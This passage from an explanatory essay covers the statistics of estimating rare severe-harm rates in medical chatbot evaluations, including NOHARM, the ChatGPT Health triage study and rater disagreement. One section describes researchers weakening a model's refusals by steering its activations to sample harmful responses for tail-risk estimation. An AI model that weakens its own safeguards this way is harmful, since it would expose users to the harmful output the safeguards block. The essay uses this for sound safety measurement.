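The same problem affects tests of language models. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated a model that answers test questions correctly at a known rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1, generated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the 95% Wald intervals did so only 92.5% of the time. An exact calculation for the same set-up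 puts their average coverage at about 77% with 10 questions and 50% with 3.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval, whose coverage stayed close to the nominal level in small samples. They consider the Clopper–Pearson interval too wide for general use. Bootstrap intervals, like Wald intervals, contained the true value too rarely. This is another reason to doubt the Copilot study's interval of 10% to 40%, though that study's data were not simple yes-or-no results.

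The simulated rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the averages probably overstate how well the Wald interval performs for severe-harm rates, which are usually near the low end, where it performs worst. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, concentrated on rates from 50% to 95%, which are typical of how often a text classifier is right. The arithmetic is symmetrical, so estimating a classifier's 95% accuracy is the same problem as estimating a chatbot's 5% severe-harm rate. With fewer than 50 texts and high rates, Wald coverage was often below 90% and sometimes 60% or less. The Wilson, Agresti–Coull and Clopper–Pearson intervals all did much better, and Anglin slightly prefers Agresti–Coull because it is simple.

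Anglin also simulated *nested* data, in which each person contributes several texts, so the observations are related. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, an Agresti–Coull interval based on the effective sample size contained the true proportion in 93.0% of simulations. A further correction for the small number of people raised this to 94.7%.

The Wilson interval also has poor coverage at some very low rates. If the true rate is just under 0.9%, a single severe answer in 20 puts the lower limit above it, and coverage falls to about 84%. *Construction of Confidence Intervals* (2018) found such dips near 0% and 100% in samples of 100, and reported better coverage there for a Bayesian interval made of the most plausible rates. The dip matters little for safety purposes because the interval overstates the minimum harm, while its upper limit is still above the true rate.

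### No severe answers

If the true rate is *p*, one random answer is harmless with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent answers are all harmless with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

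*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the *rule of three*. The exact solution is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Answers graded | 95% upper bound, none severe | Rule of three | 95% upper bound, one severe | Chance of a clean sample if 1% are severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 21.6% | 82% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 4.7% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | 1.6% | 5% |

A sample of 20 with no severe answers is compatible with a severe rate of one in seven. This calculation treats the target population as unlimited. If the hospital cares only about its 500 answers, finding none severe in a sample of 300 leaves 200 unread, and the upper bound falls from 1% to 0.6%, or 3 severe answers in the set. The correction is negligible for a sample of 20.

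Drug safety has relied on the rule for decades. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and notes that regulators require it for side effects that nobody observed in a trial. The rule also applies to subgroups, with the subgroup's size as *n*. If a hospital has 300 clean answers and 20 of them concern children's doses, the bound is 1% overall but 14% for children's doses.

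The bound is easy to mistake for an estimate. The same review warns of a paradox in which a side effect absent from the trials is listed as more common than it really is. "Up to 14% of answers could be severe" fairly describes how little 20 answers can rule out, but reporting it as a 14% severe-harm rate would be wrong.

The rule of three is useful for planning a study only if a count of zero is a realistic outcome. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes the planning of a study of methoxyflurane, an inhaled painkiller. The planners considered 1,250 patients feasible and calculated that if none had liver problems, the true rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000 with 95% confidence. But they expected about 16 such events, since some patients develop liver problems whatever painkiller they take, so they added comparison groups.

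A count of zero also depends on how hard people looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to check how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers followed, and for how long. The report must also give the number graded. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% without a denominator or a rounding convention doesn't establish that the count was zero. The result could be 0 in 20, 0 in 2,000, or 4 in 1,000 rounded down.

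### One-sided or two-sided

The bounds in the last table are *one-sided*, so the whole 5% chance of error is on the side of understating the harm. The earlier intervals are *two-sided*, with 2.5% on each side. For 0 in 20, the two-sided Clopper–Pearson upper limit is 16.8% and the one-sided bound is 13.9%. The hospital needs 299 clean answers to get the one-sided bound below 1%, and 368 to get the two-sided upper limit below 1%.

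A one-sided upper bound on the severe-harm rate suits a safety decision because the concern is that the chatbot may be less safe than the sample suggests. A two-sided interval assigns half of the error allowance to a lower limit, so experts must read more answers to reach the same upper limit, with no benefit to that decision.

The argument for reporting a two-sided interval is that people use a published rate for different purposes. A critic trying to show that the chatbot is dangerous needs the lower limit, and so does a developer deciding whether a fix is urgent. One-sided bounds can also be abused by choosing the side after seeing the count. A team that reports a 95% upper bound when the count is low and a 95% lower bound when it is high can be wrong up to 10% of the time overall. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*,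 keep the two-sided error allowance of α/2 even when they observe no harmful outputs, so their zero-count bound is 1 − (α/2)^(1/*n*).

Either choice is defensible if the team makes it before grading. For a one-sided safety bound, Clopper–Pearson is the safest of the four methods, although Bowyer's team found it too wide in general. The one-sided 95% Wilson bound for 0 in 20 is 11.9%, but a chatbot with a true rate of 12% would produce 20 answers without severe harm nearly 8% of the time, more often than the 5% that a 95% bound allows. The one-sided Wald bound is far worse because it is zero for 0 in 20.

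### Choosing a prior

With a uniform prior, the Bayesian 95% upper bound for 0 in 20 is 13.3%, close to the Clopper–Pearson figure. The other common default is the *Jeffreys prior*, Beta(½, ½), which puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%. For the same 20 answers, it lowers the bound to 9.0%.

Statisticians often recommend the Jeffreys interval for small samples. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) cites a well-known comparison that favoured both it and Wilson's interval. The Jeffreys interval performs well on average, but its upper bound performs poorly when a sample contains no severe cases. If the true rate were 9.1%, just outside the bound, a sample of 20 answers would still contain no severe cases about 15% of the time. The uniform prior is more cautious here because it gives less weight to rates near 0%. That is probably too little weight for most chatbots, but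 it errs on the side of caution.

An *informative* prior can include earlier evidence. Suppose the hospital believes, from experience with a previous version, that about 1% of answers are severe, and expresses this as Beta(1, 99). The upper bound is 3.0% before the experts read any answers and 2.5% after they read 20 and find none severe, so the low bound comes almost entirely from the prior.

An informative prior based on an earlier version's grades could be reasonable if experts graded that version thoroughly and the new one differs little from it, since ignoring their work would waste scarce expert time. Bowyer and colleagues object that reliable prior information is usually unavailable and that an arbitrary choice introduces bias. They used a uniform prior throughout. When they tested it on simulated models whose true rates clustered in a narrow range, the intervals were too wide in small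 samples, though the problem faded fairly quickly as the data grew. A hospital that uses an informative prior for a safety claim should publish the uniform-prior result alongside its own, so readers can see how much of the conclusion came from the new grades.

### How many answers to grade

The number of graded answers a hospital needs depends on what it wants to find out. To estimate a severe-harm rate of about 20% to within ten percentage points either way, it needs 61, according to Anglin's calculations for the Agresti–Coull interval. It needs 245 to estimate the rate to within five points and 983 to within two and a half.

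A fixed margin makes less sense when severe answers are rare. An estimate of 1%, give or take 2.5 percentage points, is nearly useless. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* argues for setting the margin relative to the rate. To estimate a rate of 1% to within half a point, the hospital would need about 1,500 answers, of which about 15 would be severe.

A small sample can hardly distinguish a severe-harm rate of 1% from one of 2%. The chance of finding no severe answers in a sample of 20 is 82% if the rate is 1% and 67% if it is 2%, so finding none is only weak evidence for the lower rate. With 1,000 graded answers, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson upper bound is below 2% if the experts find 12 or fewer severe answers. This would happen about 79% of the time for a chatbot with a true rate of 1% and about 4% of the time for one with a rate of 2%. Grading 1,000 answers at half an hour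 each would take 500 hours of expert time. Comparing two chatbots takes more answers because both rates are uncertain. To detect a difference between 1% and 2% with 80% probability, using a conventional two-sided 5% test, the hospital would need about 2,300 answers from each.

A sample with no severe answers could distinguish the two rates with less grading, but the hospital can't count on getting one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures evidence by how much more likely a result is under one rate than under another. By that measure, 227 answers with none severe are ten times as likely at a 1% rate as at 2%. Even at a true rate of 1%, however, a chatbot would produce such a sample only about 10% of the time, so the experts would usually find a severe answer and have to continue grading.

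Kaur argues that this kind of calculation supports some safety tests and rules out others. With 520 prompts, the size of a public set called AdvBench, a clean result favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by more than ten to one, but it favours 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to one. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't double the odds in favour of the lower of two rates, one half the other, if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks for such rare harms and look for other kinds of evidence.

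### When random sampling would almost never find a severe output

If one output in 10,000 is severe, a random sample of 500 has about a 5% chance of containing one. Two 2026 papers use methods from engineering and physics that make rare events happen more often, then correct the estimated rate for the increase.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use *importance sampling*. They estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful response to one particular prompt, since the same model can refuse a request 9,999 times and then comply. They first make an unsafe version of the model by changing its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, in a way that weakens its tendency to refuse. They collect responses from the unsafe version and have an automated rater mark the harmful ones. The estimate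 is

(1/*m*) Σ *h*ᵢ × *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)

where *m* is the number of responses, *h*ᵢ is 1 if response *x*ᵢ is harmful and 0 otherwise, and *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the original and the unsafe version produce that exact response. This is inverse-probability weighting again, applied to the generation of text. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful response, that response counts as a thousandth of one. If half of its responses were harmful and all had that weight, the estimate for the original model would be 0.05%.

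The weights become erratic when the unsafe version differs too much from the original, so Angell and colleagues blend the two versions or use the unsafe one to generate only the first part of a response. They tune these settings on a tenth of the prompts.

One study tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely response to each. When 10,000 responses to each request were sampled at random, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of the requests. Importance sampling generally matched these brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses.

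The comparison left out requests that produced no harmful responses in 10,000 samples, so it doesn't test the method on the rarest cases. The brute-force figures are also uncertain. For 10 harmful responses in 10,000, the Clopper–Pearson interval is about 0.05% to 0.18%.

The probability of a harmful response also depends on how a request is worded. Angell's team had another model paraphrase each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful response from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how a chatbot behaves when thousands of people word the same request differently.

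*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses multilevel splitting, which breaks one very unlikely event into a series of moderately unlikely steps. If each of six steps has a probability of one in ten given the one before, the whole event has a probability of one in a million, and each step is common enough to measure. The procedure starts with a population of random points and scores each by how close it is to the event. It discards the points that score below a cutoff, copies the rest, and moves the copies at random without letting them fall below the current cutoff. It repeats this until the points reach the event, then multiplies the measured probabilities.

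Parulekar and Liu estimated how often a model given random input would rank one particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely to come next. The true probabilities, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, came from running each model more than four billion times on each type of input. Earlier methods that search through possible inputs often found no example and estimated zero, the same failure as the Wald interval for 0 in 20. Parulekar and Liu avoided most of these zeros by moving points through the model's activations instead of its input text.

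Whether splitting was the best method depended on how overestimates and underestimates were weighted. When they counted about equally, splitting beat the strongest rival on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the rival did better because its estimates tended to be too high. For severe harm, the heavier penalty on underestimates seems closer to what a hospital would want.

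Parulekar and Liu describe their method as a diagnostic, not a certification. Their models had only one to four layers, compared with dozens in the models people use, and the event they studied, a single token, is much simpler than dangerous medical advice. The method also relies on an approximate description of the model's normal activations, and some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any possible text.

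Nazeri and colleagues take another approach, which gives a lower bound on the probability that a model responds harmfully to a given prompt. A model writes one token at a time, and the probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of each token choice. They search for harmful responses and add up their exact probabilities. Even if the search misses some, the total can't exceed the true probability of harm for that prompt, provided the rater is right about the responses it labels harmful. The method can therefore show that a model exceeds a limit on harm, but not that it meets one.

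All three methods need access to the model's internals, which a hospital renting a commercial chatbot doesn't have. They also need harm labels for hundreds or thousands of responses. In practice, an automated rater has to supply these labels, and its errors directly affect the estimate. Two-phase sampling remains the realistic option for the hospital.

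## Repeated runs and related cases

The intervals in the previous section are valid only if the graded answers are independent. Evaluators often break that condition deliberately, by asking a chatbot the same question many times or writing several versions of one patient story. This produces more answers with little extra work, but they mostly add information about the cases the evaluators already had.

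Suppose the hospital asks its chatbot the same question about the blood thinner warfarin 1,000 times, and 300 of the answers are severe. The severe-harm rate for that question is 30%, with a 95% interval of about 27% to 33%. This estimate is precise, but the hospital still knows nothing about the chatbot's answers on insulin. To estimate a rate for patients' questions in general, it has to sample more questions.

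### The design effect

Grades vary for two reasons. Some questions produce severe answers more often than others, and the same question can produce a severe answer on one run and a harmless one on the next. The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ (rho), is the share of the variance that comes from differences between questions. It ranges from 0, where one severe answer to a question makes another no more likely, to 1, where all the answers to a question get the same grade.

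Say every question has *m* answers. The variance of their sum contains *m* variances, one per answer, and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances, one for each ordered pair of answers. Each covariance equals ρ times the variance of a single answer. Independent answers would have only the *m* variances, and dividing the full sum by those gives the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of answers divided by the design effect. If the hospital's 20 graded answers were five answers to each of four questions, and ρ were 0.5, the design effect would be 3 and the 20 answers would be equivalent to 6.7 independent ones. If ρ were 1, they would be equivalent to four.

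Extra runs soon add little precision. As *m* grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of questions divided by ρ. With ρ at 0.5, four questions can never be worth more than eight independent answers, however many the hospital collects, and unlimited runs on 100 questions would give the same precision as a single run on 200.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of language-model tests, describes the same limit in terms of variances. For *n* questions with *K* answers each, the variance of the average score is

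(Var(*x*) + E[σ²]/*K*)/*n*

where Var(*x*) is the variance between questions and E[σ²] is the average variance between answers to the same question. Only the second part shrinks with more runs. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, which makes ρ one third. A second answer per question then cuts the variance by a third, four answers cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

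Running each case a few times is worthwhile when new cases are hard to obtain and extra runs are easy. Repeated runs are also the only way to find out whether a chatbot that answered a question safely once does so reliably.

### Clustered standard errors

Evaluators rarely know ρ in advance, and their cases may have different numbers of answers. A *clustered standard error* deals with both problems by measuring how alike the related answers turned out to be. (A standard error is the typical size of the random error, and the Wald interval extends 1.96 of them either way.) Miller gives this formula:

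SE(clustered) = √[SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (*s*_ic − *s̄*)(*s*_jc − *s̄*)]

SE is the ordinary standard error, *n* is now the total number of answers, *s*_ic is the grade of answer *i* to case *c* (1 if severe, 0 if not), and *s̄* is the overall rate. The sums run over every pair of answers to the same case. The products tend to cancel out if the answers are unrelated, but if answers to the same case tend to fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

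For 4 severe answers out of 20, the ordinary standard error is about 9 percentage points. If all four came from one of the hospital's four questions, the clustered standard error is about 17 points. But if each question produced exactly one severe answer, the clustered formula gives 2 points, which is far too low for so little data. Four questions are too few to measure how much questions differ, and no formula can make up for that.

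Miller calculated ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic's models on three public tests. MGSM contains 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. Its clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one, which implies a design effect of 3.5 and a ρ of about 0.28, so its 2,500 questions gave about as much information as 700 independent ones. The ratio was 3.05 on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test, so clustering sometimes makes little difference. These statistical methods aren't new, and *evalci* (2026), a software library that calculates these errors for repeated answers, implements only routines that its developers call decades old.

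The bootstrap can also handle related answers if it draws whole cases with replacement and keeps all the answers to each one. Drawing individual answers would treat related answers as independent. The method still needs a reasonable number of cases, since four cases give only 35 different combinations.

### NOHARM

In the abstract of the first version of NOHARM (December 2025), Wu and colleagues reported potential severe harm in "up to 22.2%" of cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 21.6% to 22.8%. They ran 31 models on the benchmark's 100 cases, in ten trials and with two prompts.

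An interval of 0.6 points either way is too narrow for 100 cases. Even 2,000 independent responses (100 cases, ten trials, two prompts) would give an interval of about 1.8 points either way. According to their methods, Wu and colleagues calculated the intervals from the means of repeated trials, so the intervals reflect how much a model's average would change if they ran it again on the same 100 cases. They leave out how much the rate would change with 100 different cases.

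For 22 severe cases out of 100 independent ones, the Wilson interval is 15% to 31%, about 13 times as wide. Even that range is optimistic for consultations in general, because it assumes the cases were drawn at random. Three physicians picked 149 candidates with enough detail and clinical significance from a random sample of 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford, so routine questions with obvious answers had little chance of being included. Specialists then approved the final 100, ten for each of ten specialties.

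#### The worst of 31 models

The words "up to" also matter, because 22.2% is the rate for the worst of the 31 models. PPC Land left them out of its title, *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors*, which made the worst result sound typical.

Picking the worst result also tends to exaggerate it. Suppose 31 models all had a true severe-harm rate of 15% of cases, and each was tested on its own random set of 100 cases. The worst observed rate would be about 23% on average. The exaggeration in NOHARM is probably smaller, since all the models were tested on the same cases and differed in quality. But an interval calculated for one model alone doesn't account for that model being picked out of 31 because of its bad score.

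#### Doing nothing

Readers also need a comparison to interpret a rate of 22.2%. Wu and colleagues included a "No Intervention" baseline, in which the patient gets no recommendations. It had 29 severe errors in the 100 cases. Doing nothing scores badly because NOHARM counts omissions, such as failing to order a critical test, as well as harmful advice.

#### The enlarged version

In 2026 Wu and colleagues published a larger version with ten variants of each case, for a total of 1,100 tasks. Physicians chose the variants so that the details changed but the right recommendations did not. The main analysis covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Severe-harm rates ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and doing nothing had potential for severe harm in 37%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Wu and colleagues warn that their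 automated rater was very strict about omissions and often counted an action as missing if the model had only implied it.

The new version handles uncertainty much better. Its bootstrap resamples whole base cases within each specialty because results for variants of the same case were so alike, with an intraclass correlation between 0.5 and 0.85. With 11 versions of each case, this gives a design effect of 6 to 9.5, so the 1,100 tasks are equivalent to about 115 to 185 independent cases. Phull (2026) nevertheless describes the tasks as "1,100 physician-derived clinical scenarios" in *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety*. Phull is chief medical officer of Doximity, whose clinical AI tool did well on the benchmark.

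The abstract now gives the 24.6% without an interval. Treating it as a share of 100 independent cases gives an interval of roughly 17% to 34%. The rise from 22.2% is small compared with that range, and the set of models changed between versions, so the rise is not evidence that medical AI got worse.

The comparison with doctors has also improved. In the first version, ten physicians answered 30 cases chosen by Wu's team, so the result depended on a few people and on the choice of cases. The new version includes a randomised study of 101 physicians, who wrote 606 care plans covering all 100 base cases. Each physician answered two cases without AI, two with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Physicians did better with access to AI, though still worse than the leading models alone. Plans by the same physician or for the same case are related, so the statistical model includes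 separate terms for physician and case.

### ChatGPT Health and four emergencies

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) examined how urgently ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's chatbot feature for health questions, told people to seek care. Testing began on January 9, 2026, two days after the feature launched. The study reported that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. This is a rate of missed emergencies rather than of severe harm, but the same statistics apply.

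The 960 chatbot responses in the study by Ramaswamy's team came from 30 clinical scenarios. The team wrote each scenario in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as laboratory results. They put each of these 60 vignettes to the chatbot under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and gender, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms. The chatbot had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department now.

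Only four of the vignettes had the emergency department as their single correct answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues confirmed this count after a peer reviewer questioned the sample size. The four vignettes came from two scenarios, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The chatbot answered each vignette under 16 conditions and under-triaged in 33 of the 64 responses.

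Readers can work out the result for each vignette from the published breakdowns. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported 28 misses for asthma and 5 for ketoacidosis, and gave separate rates for the versions with and without measurements. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) counted 15 misses for the symptom-only asthma vignette in the released data.

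| Emergency vignette | Under-triaged responses |
|---|---|
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 13 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 5 of 16 |

The chatbot nearly always missed the asthma attack and usually caught the ketoacidosis. The 51.6% is an average of these two very different results, and a third emergency could have moved it a long way in either direction. How wide the interval should be depends on what counts as a case:

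| Treatment of the 64 responses | ρ | Effective sample size | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent responses | 0 | 64 | 40% to 63% |
| Four vignettes, 16 responses each | 0.5 (assumed) | 7.5 | 22% to 80% |
| Two scenarios, 32 responses each | 0.67 (estimated from the counts) | 2.9 | 13% to 88% |

The 0.5 in the second row is illustrative, though the counts for the four vignettes suggest about 0.6. Two scenarios are far too few to estimate ρ reliably, so the last interval is only a rough guide, but it does show that the 64 responses can't support a general rate for emergencies.

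The same reviewer made this point about the whole study, saying that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if the variations hardly affect its output. Ramaswamy and colleagues accepted that the small emergency sample limited the precision of their rates, but answered that the failures were unambiguous and could harm patients. That is a good defence of the asthma finding, because a chatbot that sends the same asthma patient to the wrong place 28 times out of 32 handles that case badly, regardless of how it handles others.

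During the review, Ramaswamy's team tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and the chatbot sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Adding these to the original 64 responses would lower the under-triage rate from 51.6% to 17%. Neither figure is the true rate for emergencies, because neither set of scenarios was a sample of the emergencies that real users bring to the chatbot. The two tests were also more than two weeks apart, so OpenAI may have updated the model between them.

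Ramaswamy and colleagues also argued that their error rates were probably a lower bound for real use, because real patients describe their symptoms less clearly than vignettes do. Unclear descriptions may well make triage harder, but the real rate could be far below 51.6% if actual emergencies include many strokes and few borderline asthma attacks.

### Forced choices and free text

Fraile Navarro and colleagues suspected that the answer format caused much of the measured failure. The original prompt made the chatbot choose one of four letters, told it to use only the information in the message, and ruled out clarifying questions. People who use health chatbots don't normally impose these restrictions.

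Their first experiment used 17 scenarios of their own and five models available to developers. For an asthma case, they ran each model 25 times requiring a single-letter answer and 25 times allowing free text. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of the 25 single-letter answers, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. All three recommended it in every free-text answer. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. Because these runs all repeat one case, they are strong evidence that the format can change the result for that case, but little evidence of how often it matters in other cases.

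The second experiment used the original study's 60 vignettes, without the 16 conditions, and six models. On the four emergency vignettes, the under-triage rate depended heavily on the format:

| Format | Emergency under-triage |
|---|---|
| Original prompt with forced letter | 17% |
| Original wording, free-text answer | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message, free-text answer | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message, forced letter | 21% |

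This time free text made the models look worse. Every free-text miss was advice that the automated raters classed as "within 24 to 48 hours". Much of it told the patient to be seen that day, and to go straight to an emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. The raters had to put this conditional advice into one of four categories. An earlier version of the paper argued that natural conversation corrects the models' poor triage, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues now say that this doesn't hold in general.

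Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that much of the headline rate depends on the output format and on how raters convert prose to a category. Their results support that for these vignettes, but the experiment has the same weakness as the study it criticises. The 17% is 8 misses in 48 responses, all on the symptom-only asthma vignette. They acknowledge that their tests ignored the links between related vignettes, and they plan a version with clustered errors. Each format also produced new responses, so they can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored.

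They also did not test ChatGPT Health itself, which was unavailable in their region. In the original data, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four vignettes in their basic form, so the fair comparison for the 17% is 25%, based on four responses. Performance on the symptom-only asthma vignette was poor in every format, but a clinician who checked a sample of the answers doubted that the emergency department was the right answer for it.

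Ramaswamy and colleagues had already defended the forced choice during peer review, arguing that it made the results reproducible and left less room for subjective interpretation afterwards. They also added a limitation saying that open-ended conversation might produce more hedged advice. Fraile Navarro's automated raters had trouble with free text, which lends some support to the first argument. Neither format reproduces a conversation in which the chatbot asks a question and the patient answers it.

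### Psychiatric emergencies

A larger set of emergencies gives a more informative rate. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 vignettes, 28 at each of four levels of urgency. GPT-5.4 wrote the vignettes and a psychiatrist checked them. Of 415 usable responses to the emergencies, 23 (5.5%) recommended care that was too slow.

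Treating the 415 responses as independent would give an interval of about 3.7% to 8.2%. The published interval is 1.8% to 15.9%, three times as wide, because Weilnhammer and colleagues allowed for the fact that responses to related vignettes can fail together, as can responses from the same chatbot. The 23 misses came from only 9 of the 28 emergency vignettes, and 7 of them concerned one person with severe panic disorder who could no longer eat, sleep or stay safe alone. Two chatbots, Qwen3 and Llama 4 Maverick, accounted for 14 of the misses, while seven chatbots had none.

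The result for a single chatbot is much less certain. GPT-5.4 recognised all 28 emergencies, but the upper limit of its 95% interval for missed emergencies is still 12.3%. Running it more often on the same 28 would have helped little. When Weilnhammer and colleagues sent the same messages to 13 of the chatbots twice more, the three urgency ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.971, which means that three runs give only as much information as 1.02 independent ones. However, the correlation covers all four levels of urgency, so it partly reflects the obvious differences between routine cases and emergencies. Among emergencies alone, the misses may be less consistent.

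The 5.5% doesn't contradict the 51.6% from the ChatGPT Health study, since the illnesses, systems and prompts all differed. The 5.5% is better supported as a general rate because it rests on 28 emergencies instead of four and depends less on a single scenario. But it also depends on the answer key, and the under-triage rate was 8.1% when Weilnhammer and colleagues counted only vignettes that at least 75% of clinicians had rated as emergencies.

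### Rates for a fixed set of cases

Benchmark authors can reply that they meant to describe only the cases in their benchmark. Miller's formulas assume that the questions come from an infinite, unseen population, and nobody drew NOHARM's cases that way. If the target population is just those 100 cases, the choice of cases adds no uncertainty, and an interval based on repeated trials is the right one.

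This reply is sound if the decision depends only on the cases tested. A hospital might restrict its chatbot to 50 approved questions and test all 50. More runs of those questions would narrow the uncertainty that the hospital cares about. The reply also holds when a developer reruns the same cases after an update to check whether anything broke.

Comparing models on a shared benchmark is a partial exception. If the claim is only that one model did better than another on these cases, the choice of cases adds no uncertainty. If the claim is that it would also do better on new cases, clustering matters again, but less than for the rates themselves, because the models tend to find the same cases hard. Miller recommends analysing the difference between the models on each question:

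SE(difference) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

Suppose two models have severe-harm rates of 22% and 12% on the same 100 cases. If we ignore the correlation between their results, the 95% interval for the difference runs from just below zero to 20 points. Accounting for a correlation of 0.5 narrows it to about 3 to 17 points, enough to conclude that the second model is safer on cases like these. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends this to any number of language models, using a single statistical model of the scores that treats the questions as a random sample. Because of this correlation, a benchmark can rank models fairly well even when its estimate of each model's rate is rough.

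The reply fails when someone uses the rate to describe patients, doctors' questions or AI medical advice in general. Wu and colleagues state in their methods that the harm rates describe the selected cases and not real-world clinical events. But they also present NOHARM as evidence about the safety of tools that physicians already use, and readers who want to judge that safety need the much wider interval based on cases.

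## Disagreement and error among expert raters

The calculations so far assume that every expert grade is correct. In practice, experts miss dangerous answers, flag harmless ones, and disagree about what counts as severe. When severe answers are rare, false alarms from even careful experts can make the estimated rate several times too high.

### Combining seven opinions

Suppose seven experts independently mark each of the hospital's 20 answers as severe or not. They then meet to discuss the answers they disagreed on and settle on a verdict for each. This invented table groups the answers by the number of severe votes they received before the meeting.

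| Severe votes (of 7) | Answers | Total severe votes | Severe by majority | Severe if one vote is enough | Severe after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 31 | 3 | 11 | 5 |
| Rate | | 22% | 15% | 55% | 25% |

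The 22% is the *mean share* of severe ratings (31 of 140), or the chance that a randomly chosen expert would call a randomly chosen answer severe. Majority voting counts answers instead, but an answer that three of seven experts rated severe is treated the same as one that none did. The group classified two more answers as severe than the majority vote did because, for each one, someone pointed out a drug interaction that most of the others had missed.

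Counting an answer as severely harmful if any one expert flags it is a reasonable way to search for problems, but it estimates the rate of harm poorly because the estimate rises with the size of the panel. If each expert wrongly flags 3% of harmless answers, and their errors are independent, a panel of seven will flag about 19% of them.

The Copilot study's 22% is also a mean share. With 31 severe ratings in total, most of the experts could have considered anywhere from zero to seven answers (35%) severe. The count would be zero if ten answers had three severe votes each and an eleventh had one, and seven if seven answers had at least four each. Andrikyan and colleagues calculated how well the seven experts agreed, but put the result in a supplementary table.

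Discussion can correct oversights, but it can also let the most senior or most stubborn person decide everyone's grades. A different panel might reach a different verdict after discussion. Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016), in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, cite a study from 2000 whose title states that discussion between reviewers "does not improve reliability" in judging hospital quality. If the experts meet, they should record their independent grades first, since nobody can reconstruct them afterwards.

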